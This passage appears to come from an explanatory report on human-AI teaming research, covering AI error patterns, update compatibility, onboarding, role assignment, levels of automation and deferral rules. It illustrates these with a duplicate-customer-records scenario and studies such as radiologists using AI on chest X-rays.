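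Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule, such as failing on all small circles. Workers gradually learned these rules from the result of each choice, though not always directly. One worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour made no difference. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

Workers earned more when the rule describing Marvin's errors had one part, such as "red squares", than when it had two, such as "red squares or small circles". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, workers still improved with practice, but when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the rest, their share of correct choices stayed close to 50%.

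The payments may exaggerate that last result. When Marvin made errors on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its answer on them earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had much less to gain from learning the rule. Each condition had just 25 workers. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed people who tried and couldn't learn.

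Nobody told the workers the rule, so the experiment shows which patterns people can discover for themselves. A written description could spare them the mistakes of the early rounds, but it could not simplify a messy pattern. If the agent also makes errors on scattered records that have nothing in common, the employee will accept those errors even if she follows her page of rules perfectly.

### When a better AI makes the team worse

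An accurate description goes out of date when the AI changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this in the same game. Marvin started with 80% accuracy. At that level, accepting every answer earns nothing on average, because the 4-cent gains and 16-cent losses cancel out. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%.

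For one group, the improved Marvin failed on the same kind of object as before. For another, it failed on a narrower kind, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For the third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Updates without new errors increased the team's earnings. The update with new errors left the team worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because workers kept trusting it on the wrong objects until they learned the new pattern.

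The same thing can happen with the customer records. Suppose the company switches to a model that gets 190 of the 200 pairs right instead of 180. It makes only 2 errors among the 40 pairs with a shared surname and address, but 8 among the other 160, all on customers who changed their surname when they married. The old model had judged those 8 pairs correctly. The employee doesn't know this and keeps to her page of rules:

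| | Old model | New model, old rules | New model, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pairs the employee decides | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Pairs on which she accepts the agent's answer | 155 of 160 | 152 of 160 | 178 of 180 |
| Team | 187 | 184 | 194 |

The agent gets 10 more pairs right, but the team gets 3 fewer right. This happens because the employee spends her effort on pairs that the agent now handles better than she does, and accepts its new errors. The last column shows the result when someone tells her about the change. If the 8 new errors all fall among 20 pairs with a possible change of surname, she can decide those 20 herself and leave the rest to the agent.

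Bansal and colleagues measure how disruptive an update is with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example, the new model correctly handles 172 of the 180 pairs that the old model got right, so C is 0.96. Even when the score is high, the team can perform worse with the new model if its new errors fall where people have stopped checking.

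Compatibility scores can also be far lower. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 cases and then trained replacements on 5,000, using real data but no human participants. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, a standard measure of performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the compatibility score was only 0.40. The researchers then penalized new errors during training, which made updates more compatible while reducing performance only slightly. Beyond a certain point, further compatibility did reduce performance noticeably.

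A company that rents its model from a supplier can't add that penalty, but it can check each new model for new errors before switching. It could keep the 200 pairs with their correct answers, run the new model on them, and list the pairs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The employee would then know which line of her page to change. The game experiment compared kinds of update but did not test such a notice, so the gain of ten pairs from new rules is only an illustration.

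### Training people when to rely on the AI

People may also need practice in applying a description. Researchers call this training onboarding. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a program that writes rules automatically. It compares people's answers with the AI's and looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, for example as "empty highways at night".

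The training starts with a card that gives the accuracy of the AI and of people working alone. A lesson on each group of cases follows. The learner tries a case with the AI's answer on screen and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees a description of the group, the accuracy of people and the AI on it, more examples, and advice on whether to use the AI there. At the end, she repeats the lessons in which she made a mistake.

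Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with online workers on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI was 78% accurate and people alone were 72% accurate. Onboarding raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. This is direct evidence that teaching people about an AI's errors can improve results. However, the training combined written rules with practice and feedback, so the rules alone may help less.

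In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to marketing, with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that got 69% of them right. Onboarding made no difference here. Showing people the advice during the task, without any training, made their results worse.

People can use accuracy figures for a group of cases only if they can recognise which cases belong to it. According to the card for the traffic-light task, the AI was 86% accurate on images with no traffic lights and 62% accurate on images with one to four. But to use those figures, a person must already know whether the image contains a traffic light, which is the question the team has to answer. "People who share a surname and an address" is a better description because the employee can see from the records whether it applies.

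### Why language models are harder to describe

The failure with GPT-3.5 prompted Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) to ask, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, whether language models have patterns of error worth teaching, whether software can find those patterns, and whether the original experiment had measured the right thing.

They judged each group of questions by two numbers. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which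 contained 11.2% of its own errors.

A person who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would therefore have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, an error ratio of 0.5, because a more accurate model has fewer groups in which it is wrong at least a third of the time. Lowering the cut-off would add more groups, but the model would be right on most questions in them, so advice to avoid the AI there would help only people who are even more accurate. Even at a ratio of 0.5, the AI is right two times in three, and a person who overrides it must be right more often than that to improve the result.

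Software was also unreliable at finding the known patterns. Stringham and colleagues scored its descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used scored 3.25 at best, and descriptions at that level often leave out something important. The people in the 2023 experiment may have learned poor rules as a result. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, scoring close to 4 in several cases.

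To test the teaching itself, Stringham and colleagues recruited 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and made the same decisions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

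The improvement was uneven. On questions about global facts, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. No comparison group saw the questions twice without the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from extra time to think.

Stringham and colleagues argue that predicting failures is a fairer test of teaching than team accuracy, because someone may know that the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question. This helps explain the earlier result. It also means that a warning reduces errors only if the person, or someone she can ask, can do better than the AI on that case. The study did not measure team accuracy, so it does not show whether onboarding with a language model reduces a team's errors.

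The evidence for current models is even thinner. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are long out of date, and their patterns of error are a poor guide to those of their successors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect teams. Language models also make errors that are hard to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that people let errors pass when the text sounds plausible, and that training based only on benchmark scores could reinforce this habit. Telling people that a model is "95% accurate" may reinforce it too, since they still don't know which answers to check.

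Describing what an agent can and cannot do is easier for a company than for researchers studying a general model, because the company needs to know only how the agent performs on the company's records. But Stringham and colleagues point out that nobody can teach people about a failure that is missing from the test data. If the company tests the agent only on pairs of records, it will learn which customers the agent confuses, but it won't learn about the agent's tendency to email customers.

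## Assigning roles in a shared workspace

Suppose an account manager who knows the clients personally and a specialist who knows the database join the employee and the agent working on the customer records. All four share the files, the tools and a chat, but nobody has said who does what. The account manager writes in the chat that the two Mr Hendersons at one address are brothers. The agent thanks her, but her message does not change the list of merges, so the agent merges their records an hour later. The specialist also read the message but assumed that the employee was dealing with it.

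The team had the information it needed from a remark in the chat, but nobody was responsible for transferring it to the database, which led to process loss. Assigning roles could prevent this by making one member responsible for acting on such a remark, or for stopping the merge until someone has.

### Remarks that never reach the result

Nachiket Kotalwar, Rohini Das and Carolyn Rosé tested this idea on 38 data-analysis tasks about archaeology in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*. In each task, a team received tables of measurements and a question, ran analysis code and submitted a written answer with supporting evidence. A language model scored the answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers ran every task three times under each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

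A single language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played both the AI agent and its two human colleagues, so no real people took part. The data specialist was told to focus on columns, filters and calculations, and the researcher on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. The agent could see everything the team had done, but each colleague could see only the chat and their own actions.

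One task was to find the century in which copper first peaked. In a team without assigned roles, the data specialist asked the agent for broader evidence and for a check that the answer fitted the question, but the agent didn't have to do either before writing the answer. It smoothed the data, looked for a peak in the smoothed curve, and submitted the 9th century BC, whereas the reference answer was the 35th century BC. In a team with assigned roles, the specialist first checked the agent's definition of a peak, and the agent redid the calculation before writing anything. The researchers chose these two sessions to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show how often it operates.

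The agent alone averaged 0.71, and the team of three without assigned roles averaged 0.63. Teams with one colleague averaged 0.69 or 0.68, depending on the colleague. The team of three scored lowest even though it exchanged more messages than the teams with one colleague and its simulated humans did more of the work.

### A record of roles, and gates to enforce it

The researchers then gave the teams two devices. The first, called shared group memory, is a record of roles. Before starting the task, the members look at the data and the question, discuss them, and write down who knows what, whom to trust on which matters, how the work will proceed, and what evidence the answer must contain. Once they agree, the record stays fixed, and everyone can consult it during the task.

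The second device is a set of approval gates. The team uses its record to decide which actions need approval and who gives it. For example, the team might require the researcher to confirm that the answer fits the question before the agent can edit it.

With both devices, the three-member team scored 0.76. The table shows all the team scores, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Agent and data specialist | Agent and researcher | Agent and both |
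|---|---|---|---|
| Neither device | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.63 (0.06) |
| Record of roles only | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.06) |
| Approval gates only | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.06) |
| Both devices | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |

In the three-member team, the record alone recovered about half of the gain, and the gates alone recovered almost none. The proposed explanation is that the record shows who should check the calculation, while the gates stop the agent from submitting the answer before anyone has checked it. Without the record, the agent stops but may send the question to the wrong person. The gates-only teams are an imperfect test of this explanation, because the researchers assigned an approver to each type of action, while the teams with both the record and the gates chose their own.

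A standard error indicates how much an average would typically vary with a different sample of tasks. The gains from both devices in two-member teams, 0.03 and 0.05, are smaller than the standard errors of the scores themselves, so they could easily be noise. The gain of 0.13 in three-member teams is more convincing, but still uncertain. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

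√(0.06² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.08

and a common rule of thumb asks for a difference of at least twice that, or 0.16. Both kinds of team worked on the same 38 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper gives only the separate averages. By the same calculation, the unstructured team's shortfall against the agent alone (0.08) is about one standard error, and the structured team's lead over the agent alone (0.05) is less than one. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that structure helps a team of three, and very little that the team is worth having in the first place.

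The result was similar when a second language model judged how well the evidence gathered in each session supported the submitted answer. The agent alone scored 0.28, the unstructured team of three 0.19, and the structured team 0.23. These differences are also within the noise, but they don't suggest that the structured team's answers were better supported by the evidence than the lone agent's.

The simulation may understate what colleagues can contribute. The simulated researcher was the same model as the agent, given different instructions, so it had no archaeological training that the agent lacked. A real account manager knows things about the Hendersons that no agent could work out from the database.

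The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of assigning roles. The team had to study and discuss the task before starting so that they could write the record, and Kotalwar and colleagues note that their devices changed how much information the members shared and how often they could communicate. Some of the gain may come from the extra discussion. A team that spent just as long discussing the task without assigning anything would have made a useful comparison.

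### Who volunteers information

Experiments with real people suggest that a job title is only part of a role. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) examined whether a computer program could replace one member of a three-person team flying a simulated drone. Every team had a navigator who planned the route, a pilot who flew the aircraft, and a photographer who took pictures of targets on the ground. For each picture, the navigator had to tell the pilot about the target, the pilot and photographer had to agree on height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good. They communicated by typed messages.

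The teams differed only in their pilot. Ten had a program built to imitate human thinking, ten had a novice, and ten had an expert, played by an experimenter who followed a script, sending information early and asking for anything that was late. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Out of a possible 1,000 points, teams with the expert averaged 398, those with the program 293, and those with the novice 249. The program's teams did not score significantly higher than the novices' teams, and they took longer to get each picture.

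Their messages help explain the delay. Members of the expert's teams gave an average of 25.5 status updates without being asked, compared with 19.3 in the novices' teams and 14.9 in the program's. The program's teams also repeated requests more often. Members of the other teams asked fewer questions about each other's status as the missions went on, which suggests that they were learning to send information before anyone needed it. The program's teams asked equally few such questions at the start and the end.

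The program also did much better with simulated teammates than with real ones. In 120 test runs with simple simulated partners, it averaged 889 points on the pilot's own score, compared with roughly 765 for the human novices. With real partners it averaged 608. In four missions it stopped responding, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. The program is primitive beside current language models, which have no trouble with misspelt messages, but its lower scores with real partners are a reason to be careful with results from all-simulated teams.

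The expert pilots both flew and communicated better, so this experiment can't show how much the communication contributed. A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), Johnson, Demir and colleagues trained each of 30 teams in one of three ways for the same drone task. The participants believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a hidden experimenter following a script.

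Ten teams received training in coordination. They learned from slides what information each teammate had, and in a practice mission the AI pilot sent or asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. Ten other teams received training in trust. They learned from slides that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and would require persistence. In their practice mission the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again. The last ten teams received only basic training. All the teams then flew five missions, in which the researchers staged two kinds of failure. Sometimes the pilot malfunctioned, such as by repeatedly asking for information it already had. At other times the equipment failed, as when the photographer's screen lost its flight data and a teammate had to supply it.

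The coordination training made teams more likely than the basic group to overcome the pilot's errors, and faster at photographing targets. It made no difference to equipment failures, which Johnson and colleagues had expected it to help with. The trust training, which they had expected to help with the pilot's errors, did not significantly improve performance. At the end, its teams reported more trust in the pilot than the others on a single question, but their scores on a longer questionnaire were no different.

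A warning that the agent makes mistakes therefore helped these teams less than practice in exchanging information with it. However, the warning was general and, unlike the descriptions of errors in the previous section, did not identify which cases to check. The benefit of coordination training may also be short-lived. In *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues found that teams with this training volunteered information more often, but that the effect seemed to fade over time.

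For the customer records, this suggests writing down who does what, and also what each member must tell the others and when. The account manager could be responsible for listing clients in legal disputes before the agent starts, and the agent for posting each planned deletion with the date of the customer's last purchase. Nobody has tested written duties of this kind against job titles alone. In the drone experiments, the teams learned the habit of sharing information from a teammate who already had it.

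### Giving a person's place to an AI

Established teams also have unwritten roles, which can break down when a member leaves. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied this in *Super Mario Meets AI*, using a video game in which two partners collect ingredients for a recipe while avoiding collisions with another pair's characters. According to *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut, 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, and the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams after the sixth round.

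In solo rounds, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients to the humans' 6.4, and only 3% of the people outperformed it. Yet in the first round after an AI replaced one person on some teams, those teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept both people. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the final round. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating their teammates' movements and bumped into them more often.

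The neighbouring all-human pairs also did worse in the first round after the switch, though their own members had not changed. Kogut takes this as a sign that the AI caused more disruption than a new member ordinarily would. But the comparison teams had kept their original members, and an unfamiliar human might also have disrupted the neighbouring pairs. The experiment does show that putting a stronger performer into a working team can temporarily reduce the team's output.

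Weaker players suffered most after an AI joined their team. Teams with highly skilled players collected slightly more, perhaps because they could adapt their routines to it more easily. Kogut suggests that written protocols might help firms integrate AI workers, but the experiment didn't test a protocol. It also lasted only six one-minute rounds after the AI joined. Most teams recovered within that time just by continuing to play, and an office team that does the same task every day might too.

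Assigning clear roles from the start may reduce the need to anticipate what a teammate will do. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), three players handled emergencies in an imaginary city, with one in charge of the police, one of the fire service and one of hazardous materials. Many events required vehicles from more than one service. The AI players sent no messages, yet teams that mixed people and AI scored higher than all-human teams. People in the mixed teams felt they shared much less understanding with their teammates than people in all-human teams did, but this feeling didn't predict the score.

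The roles were part of the game, however, and no team played without them, so the result can't be credited to the roles. The mixed teams may have beaten the all-human teams simply because they had more good players. All-AI teams scored highest, so the mixed teams fell short of complementary performance.

### When people and agents divide the work themselves

People can also settle roles with an AI agent as they go. *Collaborating with AI Agents* reports an experiment in which Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly paired 2,234 online workers with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, though only a person could submit an advertisement. The researchers let each pair decide how to divide the work. They didn't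 tell participants whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner worked it out.

As roles emerged, people with an AI partner in effect moved from writing towards giving instructions. They sent 62% more messages and made 62% fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner. The AI did 58% of the text work, whereas a human partner does 50% on average by definition. The shift was largest among people who recognised that their partner was an AI.

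People working with an AI submitted 50% more advertisements each than people in human pairs. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.13 points lower. The human-AI teams' advertisements also resembled each other more. When the researchers ran about 2,000 advertisements on the social media platform X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

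These results describe the effect of having an AI partner instead of a human one. They can't show whether the roles that emerged were good, because every team was free to choose its own. Among people with an AI partner, those who left more of the text to it got better text but no better images. This is only a correlation, since the people who delegated more may have differed in other ways, but it suggests trying a rule that the agent writes the text and the person picks the image. One participant proposed the opposite, taking the headline and leaving the image to the agent.

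A fair test would assign that rule to half of the teams at random. In *Pairit*, Ju and Aral (2026) describe the software they used for their experiment. It lets researchers set an agent's role and permissions in one file and run live sessions with real people. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that maintains it. To show augmentation or complementary performance, the test would also need to include people working alone and the agent working alone, which the advertising experiment lacked.

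### What companies are advised to do

Current advice goes well beyond this evidence. In a 2026 course on teams of people and agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends giving every human and agent a defined role and the tools for it. It also recommends that the team keep a single roster of roles, work in one shared space, and write down its overall goal. People always set the goal, and it is written down so that the agent can suggest useful work nobody has asked for. Under this advice, the agent gets more autonomy as it proves reliable.

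In one exercise, the learner describes a real project and asks an AI to draft the roster. The draft must list who leads each job, who prepares the work, how often the job recurs and how somebody will check it. Decisions that need judgement stay with a named person. The learner then marks one job she would not yet hand to an agent. The course also has learners name who on their team would accept or reject an agent's unrequested proposal, which the team with the Hendersons could not have done.

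The lesson cites no studies. It argues that teams with agents complete tasks faster, so a misunderstanding does more damage before anyone notices. It also warns that an agent can't use information unless it is written down where the agent can find it. Both points are reasonable, and the second follows from how agents work, but neither shows that a roster reduces errors. Anthropic also sells the agents that the course teaches people to work with.

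Kotalwar and colleagues ran the closest test of a roster, in simulation, and their results only partly support the advice. The record of roles alone raised the average score in two kinds of team and lowered it in the third, but every change was small enough to be noise. The clearest gain came when software also enforced the roles. Listing the account manager as the person who checks deletions may do little if the agent can delete a record without her.

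### The cost of fixed roles

Writing and enforcing roles takes time. In the simulation, three-member teams without structure exchanged an average of 6.1 messages per task. Those with both devices exchanged 18, to coordinate about eight other actions. In two-member teams, the number rose from 3.5 to 11 or 12. Most of the increase came from agreeing on the record, since three-member teams with gates alone sent only 6.5. Simulated colleagues can exchange twelve extra messages in seconds, but three employees might need half an hour. That time is hard to justify for one small question but worthwhile for a roster they will use every week.

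Roles can also become outdated during the work. Suppose the roster assigns phone numbers to the database specialist and every doubtful merge to the account manager. If the agent can handle phone numbers without help, the specialist soon has nothing to do, while 600 merges wait for the account manager. If only she can approve them, none can proceed while she is at lunch. An informal team would probably have shared the queue.

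Reviews suggest that teams with AI members find it hard to change roles during the work. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with real participants, criticises earlier reviews for treating roles as fixed at the start, when they keep changing. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that teams of people and autonomous systems struggle to reorganise when they meet a new kind of problem, and suggests that they may be rigid in a way that all-human teams are not. It attributes their trouble with unexpected events to the systems' failure to anticipate and coordinate, so written roles are not necessarily the cause.

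The drone teams also had fixed roles, but they could still adapt to surprises as long as one member kept information moving between the others. When a new target appeared mid-mission, the odds that a team dealt with it were about four times as high with the expert pilot as with the novice.

None of these experiments compared fixed roles with roles that a team could revise. In the simulation, no one could edit the record once work began, even if the agent's first calculation showed that the team had misjudged who should check what. A company could name a deputy for each approval and let the employee reassign pending merges. She would then have to record each change where the agent can read it, or the agent would keep sending merges to someone who no longer handles them.

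## Dividing cases and functions between human and AI

If the roster makes the employee and the agent jointly responsible for duplicate records, they still have to divide the work. If they divide it by function, both work on every pair of records but do different things, for example the agent gathers the evidence and the employee decides. If they divide it by case, the agent settles some pairs alone and the employee settles the rest. Research on functions comes mostly from simulations of aviation and industrial control, while research on cases comes mostly from image classification and medicine.

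### Levels of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split tasks into four stages, each of which a person or a machine can carry out:

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The employee searches for possible duplicates | The agent lists them |
| Analysing it | The employee compares the two records | The agent estimates the chance that they belong to one person |
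| Choosing an action | The employee decides whether to merge | The agent decides |
| Carrying it out | The employee merges the records | The agent merges them |

Each stage also has levels in between. When choosing an action, the agent might offer the employee several options, or merge the records unless she objects. The levels at different stages are largely independent, so the agent could do all the analysis while the employee makes every decision.

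More automation tends to help performance while the machine works and hurt it when the machine fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments, whose participants were mostly students using simulated equipment. They ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and correlated the ranking with performance. A correlation of 1 means that performance rose with each increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with each increase.

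Onnasch and colleagues found that when automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, it was −0.34 across nine. Six of the experiments compared automation that only supplied information with automation that also recommended or chose the action. In these, the correlation was 0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed, though the second figure appears to rest on just two experiments. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever failing to take over would have serious consequences. They found no support for the common advice that a medium level of automation is best.

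Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a company can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how many errors to expect. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experiments on simple systems can predict performance in complex real work, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. AI agents differ further because their failures can be less obvious than a total breakdown. An agent that merges two brothers into one customer continues with the next pair, so the employee doesn't know that she needs to take over.

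Some researchers reject levels of automation because they seem to treat people and machines as interchangeable and to fix their jobs in advance. Defenders reply that the levels can change during the work. For example, the employee could let the agent merge exact duplicates without asking, then withdraw that permission after a bad batch. The National Academies report that people generally perform better when they set the level themselves than when the system sets it, although there are few such studies and a busy operator may have no time to change the level.

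### A deferral rule, step by step

To divide work by case, a team needs a way to decide who gets which case. A deferral rule does this by sending a case to a human when the AI is too uncertain. Hemmer and colleagues' image classifier, one of the few systems in the 2024 meta-analysis that divided the work in advance, followed a rule of this kind. For the customer records, it could work as follows:

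1. The agent gives an answer for each pair and a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right.
2. The company compares the scores with the correct answers on a set of test pairs. Of the answers scored around 0.9, about nine in ten should be right.
3. The company chooses a threshold.
4. If the score is at or above the threshold, the agent's answer stands. Otherwise, the employee decides.

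Suppose the agent again gets 180 of the 200 pairs right, and the employee is 80% accurate on every kind of pair:

| Agent's score | Pairs | Agent would get right | Employee would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 120 | 119 | 96 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Below 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 16 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the employee decides 20 pairs and the team gets 185 right. With a threshold of 0.80, she decides 40 and the team gets 187 right. With a threshold of 0.95, she decides 80 and the team gets only 183 right, because she now decides pairs that the agent handles better than she does. The best threshold is her own accuracy, 0.80. The team then gets 15 more pairs right than the 172 it got when she reviewed every proposal, and she reviews a fifth as many.

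The gain depends on how well she does on the pairs that are hard for the agent. If faded addresses and missing birthdays confuse her too, and she gets only 25 of the 40 right, the team scores 180, the same as the agent alone. The company should therefore measure her accuracy on the pairs she will actually receive.

It can also take her time into account. Let *m* be the cost of an error, *C* the cost of having her decide a pair, and *e*ₐ and *e*ₕ the chances that the agent and the employee get it wrong. Sending her the pair is worthwhile if

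m(eₐ − eₕ) > C

On pairs that score below 0.60, the agent is wrong 45% of the time and the human 20% of the time. If the human's time costs $1 per pair, she should decide these pairs whenever an error costs more than $4. For pairs that score between 0.60 and 0.80, she should do so when an error costs more than $10.

### Why people delegate badly

The employee could instead choose which pairs to hand to the agent. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), later published as *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), compared people delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to people. In the first experiment, 449 online workers each classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects by choosing from ten labels. An image classifier working alone got 77% of the photographs right.

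People working alone averaged 71.7% accuracy. People who could hand any photograph to the AI, and who knew how accurate it was, averaged 74.0%. This was not significantly better than working alone, and they would have done better by handing over every photograph. When the AI instead delegated to people every photograph for which its score was below 0.717, the average human accuracy, the team's accuracy was 87.0%. This is complementary performance, and it is not far below the 89.9% that a team would reach if it always chose the right answer when either member had it. Only three of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

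The researchers calculated the 87.0% by recombining answers after the experiment. Participants in that group classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers kept their answers only for the photographs the AI would have passed to a person. No participant was given only hard photographs, which might have tired people or made them more careful. The result stayed above 84% for every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81.

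The people who could delegate seemed able to recognise easy photographs but not to tell how hard the difficult ones were. They delegated harder photographs more often, but only among those that at least 70% of people could classify. Among the rest, they were no more likely to delegate a nearly impossible photograph than a moderately hard one.

To find out why, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to delegate to the AI. Another was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. The software enforced this rule for a third group. Accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points with the advice, which could be due to chance, and by 2.7 points with enforcement. Neither group significantly outperformed the AI working alone.

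People who received the advice delegated far more, so reluctance to use the AI can't explain the poor results. Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, which is the ability to judge what one knows. In the group that delegated freely, people's certainty only partly predicted their accuracy. They were right on 43% of the photographs they kept with a certainty rating of 1 and 87% of those with a rating of 4, so they got about one in eight wrong even when they felt sure. The company would probably do better to let the agent's tested scores decide which pairs the employee receives.

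### When one judge beats two

Under the deferral rule above, the employee decides the uncertain pairs without seeing the agent's answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether such extra information helps. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The AI based its predictions on the X-ray alone. Most of the conditions being diagnosed have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

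The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other. By contrast, seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

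Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence:

log(final odds) = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they do not. Someone who measured the AI's evidence correctly and combined it perfectly with their own would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect.

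Automation neglect alone would make the AI less useful, but not harmful. The harm came from the radiologists also counting the same evidence twice. If a radiologist's estimate and an AI's prediction both rest on the same faint shadow, the prediction adds little, but the radiologists treated it as an independent opinion. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates, when allowing for the overlap would have meant lowering them.

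The researchers then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist was therefore usually better than having both judge it. This conclusion depends on the radiologists' two mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI, so better training could change the best way to divide cases.

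This rule comes from recombined data, and no radiologist worked under it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may behave differently once they know why a case has reached them. Their analysis also considers one condition at a time, and they leave open whether the finding applies to generative AI. The gain may also be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested another routing rule on part of the same data. With no penalty for using human time, the rule improved on the best single arrangement by 0.025 on a scale where a perfect diagnosis scores 1. As the penalty increased, the rule assigned every case to the AI.

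A rule fitted to the average radiologist may also suit some radiologists badly. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI's help. Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well, which fits the metaknowledge explanation. These differences may not disappear with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that after years of using an AI for blood clots in the lungs in their daily work, radiologists still differed widely in how often they agreed with it.

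### The Swedish screening trial

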